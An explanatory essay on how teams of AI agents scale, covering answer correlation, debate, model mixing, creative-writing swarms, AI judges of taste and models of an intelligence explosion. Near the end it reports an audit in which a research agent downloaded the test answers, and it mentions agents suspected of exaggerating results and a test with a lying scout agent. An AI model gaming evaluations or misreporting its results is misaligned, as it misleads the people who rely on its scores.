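The parameter c sets the level of correlation, and β describes how fast the correlation falls as the number of agents, N, grows. If β is 0, the correlation is the same for every group size, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^β. It grows in proportion to N only if β is at least 1.

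Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The copies either answered on their own or debated, which meant revising their answers twice after reading everyone else's.

| Questions | Arrangement | c | β | Effective number of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | Separate answers | 0.93 | 0 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.2 |
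| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | Separate answers | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Debate | 0.81 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GSM-Hard (maths with numerical answers) | Separate answers | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

On the multiple-choice questions, 30 agents gave little more variety than one. On the maths problems, variety grew slowly but without a ceiling when agents answered separately. If the same trend held for much larger groups, 10,000 copies would give as much variety as about 23 independent agents. Debate removed most of this variety and limited the group to the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents.

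These effective numbers measure how varied the answers are, so a low number is not always a problem, since thirty agents that all give the right answer also count as one. Voting depends more on whether the agents are right and wrong on the same questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this too, and by that measure every arrangement had a ceiling, even on the maths problems, where much of the extra variety came from different wrong answers.

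More capable models agreed even more. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, got 87 percent of MMLU-Hard right on its own. After five copies debated, any two gave the same answer about 98 percent of the time, so a vote could correct very few of the remaining mistakes.

Debate also seems to have added little beyond what a single agent can gain by rereading its own answer. On GSM-Hard, the model started at about 10 percent. Accuracy rose by 16 points when agents read one another's answers and by 18 points when each agent only reread its own. These agents had only one another's opinions to go on, while agents in the flat teams that Park and colleagues ran could test a teammate's finding against a score.

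The law predicts well under the conditions tested. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to groups of two to five agents, then used it to predict results for groups of up to 30. For the main model, its predictions were off by 5.5 percent on average. A simpler version with constant correlation was off by 8.3 percent, so β matters mainly on the maths problems. But nearly all the models were small, and they answered short questions without tools. Agents that work on a program for hours have many more chances to diverge.

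Long tasks don't guarantee variety, however. Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, and 18 of them named their branch, a separate line of work on the code, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to each build something impressive, over half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by following rays of light. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic's agents also wrote similar fiction.

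Such agents can end up acting alike without copying one another. Each makes its own random choices, but the same model in the same situation tends to choose the same options. This can do harm as well as waste effort. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get their own work through by repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

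### Mixing models

Models trained differently should share fewer mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna built groups with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. With debate, c fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA. The ceiling rose from 1.2–1.8 effective agents to 1.8–2.9. No other change they tried clearly raised it.

Adding more families of models would lower the agreement between agents only slightly. On MMLU-Hard, the agreement score was 0.88 for two agents from the same family and 0.83 for two from different families. In a group with three equal families, about a third of the pairs come from the same family, so the average is about 0.85. With ten families like these, the average would still be about 0.84, and adding more could not bring it below 0.83.

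Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, make a stronger case for mixing different agents. They count "effective channels", or distinct lines of reasoning, so two agents that reason alike form one channel. In their model, each new channel has a probability α of uncovering evidence that the earlier ones missed, so after K channels at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. If α is 0.5, three channels leave at most an eighth. More copies of the same agent add few channels, so their benefit soon runs out.

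Yang and colleagues tested voting on seven benchmarks with three small models. Groups of identical agents improved at first and then levelled off, and two different agents could match or exceed 16 identical ones. That result depends on how the agents differ. In one comparison, the researchers kept the pool of models fixed and varied only the agents' personas, the characters assigned in their instructions. On a set of school maths problems, 16 agents scored 92.1 percent with different personas and 89.7 percent without. Judging by the steps between scores, the test appears to have had 126 questions, so the gap is about three questions. Two agents with different personas scored 87.3 percent, less than the 16 without.

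Yang and colleagues also compared a mixture of the three models with the average of the models working alone, but a user who could choose a model would want to know whether the mixture beats the best one. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 79 percent of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the strong one. Mixing therefore works best when the models are about equally good and fail on different questions.

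### When one agent knows better

A vote also goes wrong when the decisive information reaches only one member of the group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and the better option became clear only when the group combined them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes with each model.

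Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence well when they had all of it. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way. Members keep private facts to themselves, or mention them but give way when everyone else seems to agree.

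This experiment shows a drawback of giving each agent its own context window, which is one of the main arguments for teams. When agents split up a long task, each one knows only part of the information. If they don't pass on an awkward fact, the group can do worse than one agent that has read everything. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that this problem affects better models less.

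Telling agents to trust one another more would not solve the problem, because an agent that believes every report will follow a liar. In a separate test, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent correct decisions, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Newer models did better on both tests. Always siding with the majority would not work either, because the agent would ignore a colleague who has the only decisive fact.

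### Mistakes on easy questions

Even the strongest models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when one success among several tries at a group of variants was enough, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently.

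Voting could remove much of this inconsistency. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are random. A vote among three copies would be right 99.7 percent of the time, and a vote among five about 99.97 percent. But if the model is right 97 percent of the time because it always fails on 3 percent of the questions, its score stays at 97 percent however many copies vote.

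The scores don't show which of these is closer to the truth, because a model that always solves one version of a question and always fails another still gets credit for at least one success in the group. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. This makes a shared fault in the models' visual perception more likely, but that is an inference. It could be tested directly by measuring which answer a vote among copies gives for each question.

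The closest thing to such a test comes from a much more specialised task, reading images of radio fields. *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) found that, over four tries, open-weight models gave the same wrong answer every time on 25.2 percent of the questions, compared with 8.1 percent for proprietary models. A vote can't correct those answers. About a third of the open-weight models' errors came from favouring a particular answer letter, whatever the image showed. The five proprietary models got about 21 percent of the questions wrong on average. If that figure and the 8.1 percent cover the same questions, roughly two-fifths of the proprietary models' errors would remain after a vote among four copies, and voting might remove some of the rest.

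Errors can be systematic in text as well. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper on testing for success rates as high as 99.999 percent, Eungyeup Kim, Gu and colleagues gave models simple maths problems with changing numbers. The models failed repeatedly on particular versions of a problem, not at random. The researchers used this pattern to find failures with up to 156 times fewer attempts than random sampling. But they tested fairly small models, such as gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

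A better model can remove errors that all copies of an older one share. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. Tools may also help. *HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests letting an agent return to the image while it reasons, so it doesn't have to rely on its first description.

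That study also examined images on which several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, all failed. When asked to copy a misspelled word, the models gave the correct spelling. When asked to count rings, they gave wrong totals that varied between runs and between models. If copies disagree about the number of rings, the user can at least see that the answer is doubtful, and the right total may still be the most common one. With the misspelled word, even different models may agree on the wrong answer, and a unanimous vote would make it look more certain.

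## Fiction, games and other work that no test can score

A short story has no right answer, unlike a count of the rings in an image, which has one even when every copy of a model gets it wrong. Readers also disagree about which of two stories is better. Most of the teams that did well in earlier experiments had a score to aim at, so creative work tests whether more agents help without one.

### The case for more agents

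More agents can write more drafts, which gives an editor more to choose from. Some agents can act as critics and send weak drafts back. Agents can also divide up a long work, for example by assigning one agent to each character in a novel.

Noam Brown thinks the main obstacle to a good AI novel is its length. In The Transcript Desk's 2026 interview *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalled predicting in 2017, with more than 90 percent confidence, that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. With about a year and a half left, he thought the prediction was "not looking great". He said models could probably already write thought-provoking short stories, but a novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens and can take a person over a year. He also thought a suitable harness could probably get such a novel out of existing models. A harness can run a few agents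 one after another, so this fits with his guess that 10,000 agents would help little with a novel.

Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, built a harness of this kind, called Magnet. Each character has its own agent, which proposes what the character does next. A critic sends back proposals that are vague, repetitive or out of character. A narrator then chooses among the proposals and writes the next paragraph, while a shared record tracks facts such as whether a character has revealed a hidden letter. Two small AI models acted as editors, listing faults and scoring each story out of 100:

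| Method | Faults, 20 pages | Score, 20 pages | Faults, 100 pages | Score, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 208 | 76.8 | 201 | 71.0 |
| StoryBox (several agents) | 105 | 76.0 | 105 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter (several agents) | 120 | 78.2 | 106 | 74.1 |
| Magnet | 84 | 82.6 | 86 | 79.6 |

These averages cover only five stories per length. The researchers read a sample of the listed faults and agreed with more than 80 percent of them, but they did not ask readers which stories they preferred. The single model had no critic and no record of facts, so one agent that kept such a record and revised its own work might do as well.

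Magnet also shows why it is hard to keep a story unified. Characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the system replaces any goal that has lasted that long. Every 40 steps it moves the story into a new area, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family. The agent that writes the new goal sees recent paragraphs and adds a transition, but the timing of the turn depends on a step count, whereas a novelist would want the turn to develop from the story.

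*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared ways of giving a model access to a long story, and human readers noticed a related trade-off. A system with structured memory scored 84.5 out of 100 overall, and one that used the full context scored 80.1. The full-context system was slightly better on the coherence of the story's world (88 against 86) but much worse on style and creativity (72 against 82). The test covered only five story openings.

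### Do critics improve a draft?

*LLM Review* (2026) reports that agents giving one another blind peer review wrote better short science fiction than a single agent or teams that debated. However, an AI model scored the stories, and a very small model wrote them. *CraftAlign* (2026) compares a story with patterns in human and AI storytelling, then gives a separate editor guidance on how to rewrite it. Its evidence is stronger because it includes a human study, in which this guidance worked better than other revision methods.

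Critics without special training did less well in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Six agents worked on each story in turn. One planned it, one wrote it, and the others reviewed and revised it in two rounds. All the agents ran GPT-4 Turbo, an old model. Ratings from 227 people showed no reliable gain in creativity from the two rounds. By an AI model's count, 44 percent of the agents' changes and contributions to the stories were rewording. People working in the same sequence more often removed parts of a story or changed the role those parts played in the plot.

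When a person wrote the first draft, however, the agents' revisions raised its creativity rating towards that of the all-AI stories. The AI critics seem to have brought weaker drafts up to the model's usual standard without improving the model's own drafts.

### What limits the value of more drafts

Suppose N agents each write a story and a judge picks one. The earlier formula for the best of N attempts assumed that the judge could see each attempt's true quality. Now suppose that the judge's scores have a correlation r with readers' opinions. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chosen story will on average beat a typical draft by

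expected gain = r × σ × a_N

Here σ is the spread in quality among the drafts. As before, a_N grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 0.85 for three to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Adding agents raises only a_N. σ is small if the drafts are about equally good, and r is small if the judge has poor taste.

In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, an automatic judge's overall scores correlated at 0.55 with those of human readers, but for style and creativity the correlation was only 0.38. At 0.55, using the judge to pick the best of ten drafts would bring the same gain as using a perfect judge to pick the best of three. At 0.38, it would take fifty drafts. These draft counts are rough illustrations, because the correlations come from just 15 stories and the human readers also disagreed with one another.

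### How alike the drafts are

Anthropic ran a writers' workshop in which agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's work. Although the agents had no guidance on what to write about, several of them in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Stories with the same title can still differ, but this title is too specific for so many agents to have chosen it by chance.

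Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are on a much larger scale. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers per model to each. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then used them to score the similarity between answers, with scores near 1 for close matches. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

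*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang's group had compared its figures with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

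The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models, 617 answers committed to a single metaphor, and 85 percent of those compared time to a river. If each draft independently had an 85 percent chance of using the river, ten drafts would all use it about 20 percent of the time, and fifty drafts almost never would. Running more agents therefore widens the choice. But a vote would nearly always pick the river, so someone has to notice that a rarer image is better.

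Changing the prompt can also add variety without extra agents. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Li and colleagues did compare agents' stories with people's, measuring diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. Diversity was 0.53 for people's stories and 0.19 for agents' stories. Readers still rated the agents' stories as more creative, at 5.1 out of 7 against 4.4, but a reader who sees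 only one of the stories can't tell that the others are much like it.

The human writers in that experiment were paid volunteers with 20 minutes each, so the ratings do not show that agents write better than novelists. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which professional writers judged stories using tests of creativity. Stories by successful authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by AI models.

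### What discussion does to ideas

Agents that talk to one another might find ideas that none would have had alone, or they might settle on the same idea sooner. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this with research proposals. In each setting, groups of agents held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and each discussion ended with one proposal. Most of the agents ran DeepSeek-V3.

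Their main measure, the Vendi score, is the effective number of different proposals in a set. To calculate it for n proposals, they made a table of the similarity between every pair, divided it by n and found the table's eigenvalues λ_i, which show how the variation divides among separate directions. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The diversity score for a set of fifty proposals ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 50, if they have nothing in common. Five doctoral students in AI compared sets of proposals, and their majority judgement of which set was more diverse agreed with the score 87 percent of the time.

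Proposals from groups of seven agents were hardly more varied than those from groups of three, scoring about 3.3 compared with 3.1. Chen and colleagues report this as a fall in the score per agent, from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. That sounds more dramatic than it is, because each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part.

The way a group was organised mattered much more. In a separate comparison, groups of agents playing junior researchers of equal rank scored 8.1, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.7. Groups led by a senior expert also produced proposals that were very similar to one another. Agents playing senior researchers produced more variety than junior ones when all had equal standing, so seniority alone was not the cause. An AI judge rated the quality of the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9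 for the juniors' proposals.

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to keep the agents independent. Having every agent write down ideas before reading the others' gave the most variety at the start. Splitting the agents into small groups that changed each round kept them criticising one another for longer. But small groups made proposals less varied when the agents ran OpenAI's o1-mini, so their effect depends on the model. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to creative writing.

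### Eighty agents make a game

Anthropic tested creative work on a larger scale by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and agents in the same swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Every swarm ran for 12 hours on one of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

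Anthropic tried three sets of instructions for organising the swarms. In the first, it told agents only to form teams and work together. In the second, it specified the teams, including programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

The models differed greatly in how well their agents combined their work. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm proposed 876 changes to the game's code and the Opus 4.6 swarm proposed 980, but both merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on one another's files.

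Every game was still bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. The three ways of organising the swarms made little difference. Anthropic concluded that models have "poor taste in this arena" and need a lot of human direction.

Better coordination was clearly not enough to produce a good game. The extra agents' contribution is less clear, because Anthropic gives no quality scores and no comparison with a game made by one agent. A lack of taste may also be only part of the problem. A person would notice within minutes that a game runs at the wrong speed, but an agent that reads a whole screen at once might not. Cursor's agents neglected their browser's speed until their instructions mentioned it.

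### What happens when someone with taste chooses

If the agents lack judgement, the results should improve when a better judge chooses among the same drafts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested this most directly in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. They trained a small model on 1,000 AI-written passages that professional writers had edited, so that it learned to prefer the edited versions. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements about which of two texts was better written, the model was right 74 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 41 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the newer o3 was right 64 percent of the time.

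Chakrabarty and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. For each draft they generated 20 edited versions, and the trained model discarded any that it scored below the original. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edit from those that remained, and the trained model's favourite:

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
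|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| Trained model's choice | 1.58 |

Editing improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing well among the edits added a further 0.51. The random edit had already passed a first selection, so some of the 0.17 may also be due to the trained model's judgement. This is good evidence that taste was scarcer than labour, at least for short passages by models from 2024.

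But even a good judge can only choose from the drafts it is given. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the results were still nowhere near expert quality. They also used a version of the trained model to score newer models' writing out of 10. Given a prompt of about 30 words, AI models had median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. With prompts that supplied most of the content, the best of them reached about 7, while writing students given the same content scored 8.6. The researchers had trained this version to give high scores to published human writing, which may widen the gap between people and AI. But the gain from detailed prompts suggests that the models also lacked ideas.

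Li and colleagues found something similar when they put one person in an otherwise automated sequence. When the person wrote the plan, the diversity of the final stories rose from 0.19 to 0.36 without a significant loss of creativity. When people only reviewed the drafts, diversity was 0.21 and creativity was not reliably higher than in the all-AI stories. People's ideas therefore changed the stories more than their criticism did. But the reviewers were not expert editors, and they could only comment on one draft, not choose among many.

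### Can a model learn taste?

A developer could write down what makes a story good and have a model check for it, or train a model on people's choices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues compared these methods on human-written work in seven fields in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). For short stories on Reddit, they used AI models to draw up the best criteria they could, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud.

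A model using these criteria ranked a story that was popular with readers above one that was not about 66 percent of the time. A model that also learned directly from the stories and readers' votes did so about 79 percent of the time. When several stories answered the same prompt, the second model picked a readers' favourite 6 percentage points more often.

Part of readers' taste is therefore hard to put into instructions, but a model can learn it from examples. For expert-made lists of the best stories, however, Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria worked just as well as learning from examples. It is also unclear whether a model trained on human stories could pick the best of a hundred similar AI drafts.

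Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this kind of judgement. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models' stories became more predictable. When asked which of two texts was "more creative", the trained models no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the jumbled words 87 percent of the time. All of them reliably chose the story when asked which text was "better". Larger models may not have this weakness, but anyone building a harness that uses a model to pick the best story should first test the model on obvious cases like these.

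### When a person does the choosing

A person with good taste could choose instead, but reading a hundred novels of 80,000 words each would take about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks, at 250 words a minute. Reading a hundred outlines of 300 words each would take two hours. An editor could choose the best outline, have agents write only that book, and then choose among drafts of each chapter.

Having many agents propose story plans for an editor to choose from would use the extra agents where their work is easiest to judge. The experiment by Li's group suggests that a plan can keep a story distinctive through later AI revisions, although diversity fell a little with each round. But people wrote the plans in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether agents' plans would be distinctive. If a hundred agents all propose similar stories, the editor will have little to choose from.

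## AI research: what thousands or millions of agents would add

Parts of AI research are much easier to score than a story. An agent can run an experiment to test whether a new training method gives a better model for the same amount of computing. Agents that do this work may make the next model more capable, and that model could then do the research for the one after it. If this loop kept speeding up, it would lead to what forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Whether that could happen depends partly on how much faster research goes when a developer runs thousands or millions of AI researchers at once.

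### Stepping on toes

N agents make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is an exponent from growth economics. Economists following Charles Jones usually set λ below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which these economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, 100 agents make progress 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast as one agent. They therefore use about 6 times as much labour as one agent would to reach the same point.

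Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes Toby Ord's estimate that n GPT-5.6 Sol agents work n^λ times as fast as one, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. It doesn't give the data or method behind the estimate. At those values, 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Ord says the range matches economists' estimates for human teams. Noam Brown's remark that four agents finish some benchmarks in half the time implies a λ of 0.5, since 4^0.5 is 2.

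Brown's figure, like the ones from ProgramBench, is for results that a single agent would also reach. In research, there is often no guarantee that a single agent would succeed. If one agent would never have the necessary idea, the formula predicts that a million copies wouldn't have it either, though the flat teams that finished the game LP85 show that this prediction can be too pessimistic.

Understanding AI suggests that λ may be higher for AI research than for other work, because teams seem to do best on long tasks whose progress they can check. λ may also rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate.

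### What the explosion models assume

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. In a standard model, A grows at a percentage rate proportional to

L^λ / A^β

Here L is the number of researchers, and β describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. This multiplies the research effort by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. With β at 0.5, progress speeds up by 41 percent per doubling if λ is 1 and by 7 percent if λ is 0.6, but slows by 7 percent if λ is 0.4.

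Naam objects to what two such models assume about extra researchers. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, written for the research organisation Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of 1.38. The differences become enormous when the number of researchers grows a lot:

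| Exponent | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bottom of Ord's range) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 (top of Ord's range) | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| 1 (Eth and Davidson) | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 1.38 (Chan and colleagues) | 570 times | 190 million times |

The last row may not be a fair comparison. If "effective" labour includes researchers' skill as well as their number, an exponent above 1 is less surprising, but it is little evidence of what adding identical copies would do.

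Naam thinks even Ord's range is too generous for hard problems, where experiments with larger teams point to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, the loop eventually fades if every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose each doubling takes 20 percent more research and also doubles the number of researchers, which adds 30 percent of the original research effort. Progress speeds up at first, by at most 11 percent. After five doublings, the software is 32 times as efficient and progress is back to about its original pace. After ten, progress is a third slower than it was originally. Even a loop that fades can therefore have a large effect first.

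A good reply to part of this criticism is that lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Forecasters can't observe β directly, so they infer the ratio of λ to β from history. Suppose research inputs grew by 20 percent a year while software efficiency grew steadily by 30 percent. For that growth to be steady, the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ must be about 1.5 times β. A lower λ then implies a lower β, and the loop still speeds up, though more gently. If adding agents brings about the same diminishing returns as adding people, as Ord's estimate suggests, the historical evidence still applies to agents.

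Naam's criticism is therefore strongest if returns to very large numbers of agents are much worse than returns to human researchers have been. The team experiments give some reason to think they are, but most of them put every agent on the same problem and measured a score with a maximum. A laboratory has hundreds of questions to investigate at once, so its agents can work on different ones, though someone still has to combine the answers into one model.

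### A ceiling on useful researchers

Phil Trammell, who leads Epoch AI's economics team, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard models have a different flaw. They allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

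A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology", such as an accurate simulator of the factory or Anthropic's software for agent teams. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current technology can use at once. If a laboratory's tools can use only 10,000 agents, another 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

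What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the effective supply of researchers, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. In the least explosive case, the ceiling rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation might then speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

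Trammell shows why a laboratory could not avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once, however many chips it had. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Anything that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Agents therefore have to learn from one round of experiments before they choose the next, and each round takes time.

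Nobody knows how many agents AI research can use well. If the tools could already use a million, it would make no difference to the next few models. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a single flat team, it seemed to reach its limit before it had 100 agents, but splitting the agents into ten teams was enough to use them well. Trammell expects that when AI replaces people, the number of researchers who can work together will make a large one-time jump, because new copies can share code, logs and context without years of training.

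Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI can speed up research without adding researchers, for example if each agent gets better at judging which ideas to pursue. Developers might also make agents more varied than human teams, although copies currently share far too many biases. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

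### A scaling law for one to eight agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied both the number of agents and the time they had. The tasks were 30 machine-learning contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The score is the percentage of human entries that the agents' model would have beaten.

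Each agent had its own graphics processor. A program called the orchestrator kept a collection of earlier solutions and gave one or two of the better ones to any agent that became free. The agent then tried to improve the one solution or combine the two. To stop agents from exaggerating their results, the orchestrator scored each new solution on data whose answers the agents couldn't see. For comparison, the researchers ran eight agents that started from scratch on every attempt and kept the best result.

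| Arrangement | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight agents, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four agents, shared solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents, shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, shared solutions, newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The first four rows used Gemini 3.0 Pro and the last used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

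Eight agents that shared nothing were much faster than one agent but reached almost the same final score. Sharing raised that score by about 11 points. Eight sharing agents also did better than one agent with the same total computing, scoring 59.9 after 3 hours each, compared with 56.8 for the single agent after 24 hours. Going from four sharing agents to eight made no clear difference, while switching to the newer model added about 10 points after a day.

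Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarised the Gemini 3.0 results with a formula for the score P of N agents after t hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10. The formula closely fits the average scores of one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours (R² = 0.98). It implies that the best number of agents grows with the square root of the computing budget. The formula's optimum for 24 processor-hours is four agents working for six hours each. Its optimum for the 576 processor-hours that eight agents use in three days is 18 agents working for 32 hours each, but the predicted gain is only half a point.

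If the formula held far outside the range of the experiment, 100 agents would score about 86 after 72 hours, 10,000 would score 91 and a million 94. These figures give Naam little support, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a logarithmic formula in advance to get diminishing returns. They tested only four team sizes, between one and eight agents, so they can't tell whether returns stay logarithmic for a million. They also say that their finding in favour of more parallel work is specific to their system.

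The same value for the effect of team size, 4.854, also worked for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers adjusted the other two numbers using data from one and two agents, then predicted the scores of eight agents to within about 3.6 points. This suggests that how much extra agents help may depend more on how a team is organised than on which model it uses.

### Known methods and new ideas

An agent can do well in an old Kaggle contest without discovering anything, because many winning solutions are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that longer searches may simply give a model more chances to recall one. They also ran their eight-agent system on 20 tasks from recent research. It beat the best published result on 11, but an audit found problems with five of those. In the worst case, an agent had downloaded the test answers.

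The other six results looked clean, and some were large. On one task, predicting properties of molecules, the error fell by 29 percent. The agents did this mostly by combining several known kinds of model and adjusting the training, which the researchers describe as skilled contest technique and not a fundamental breakthrough. Much useful AI research is work of this kind, and more agents can do more of it.

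Agents have done less well on open-ended questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues that gave agents six days, access to graphics processors and thousands of dollars for computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

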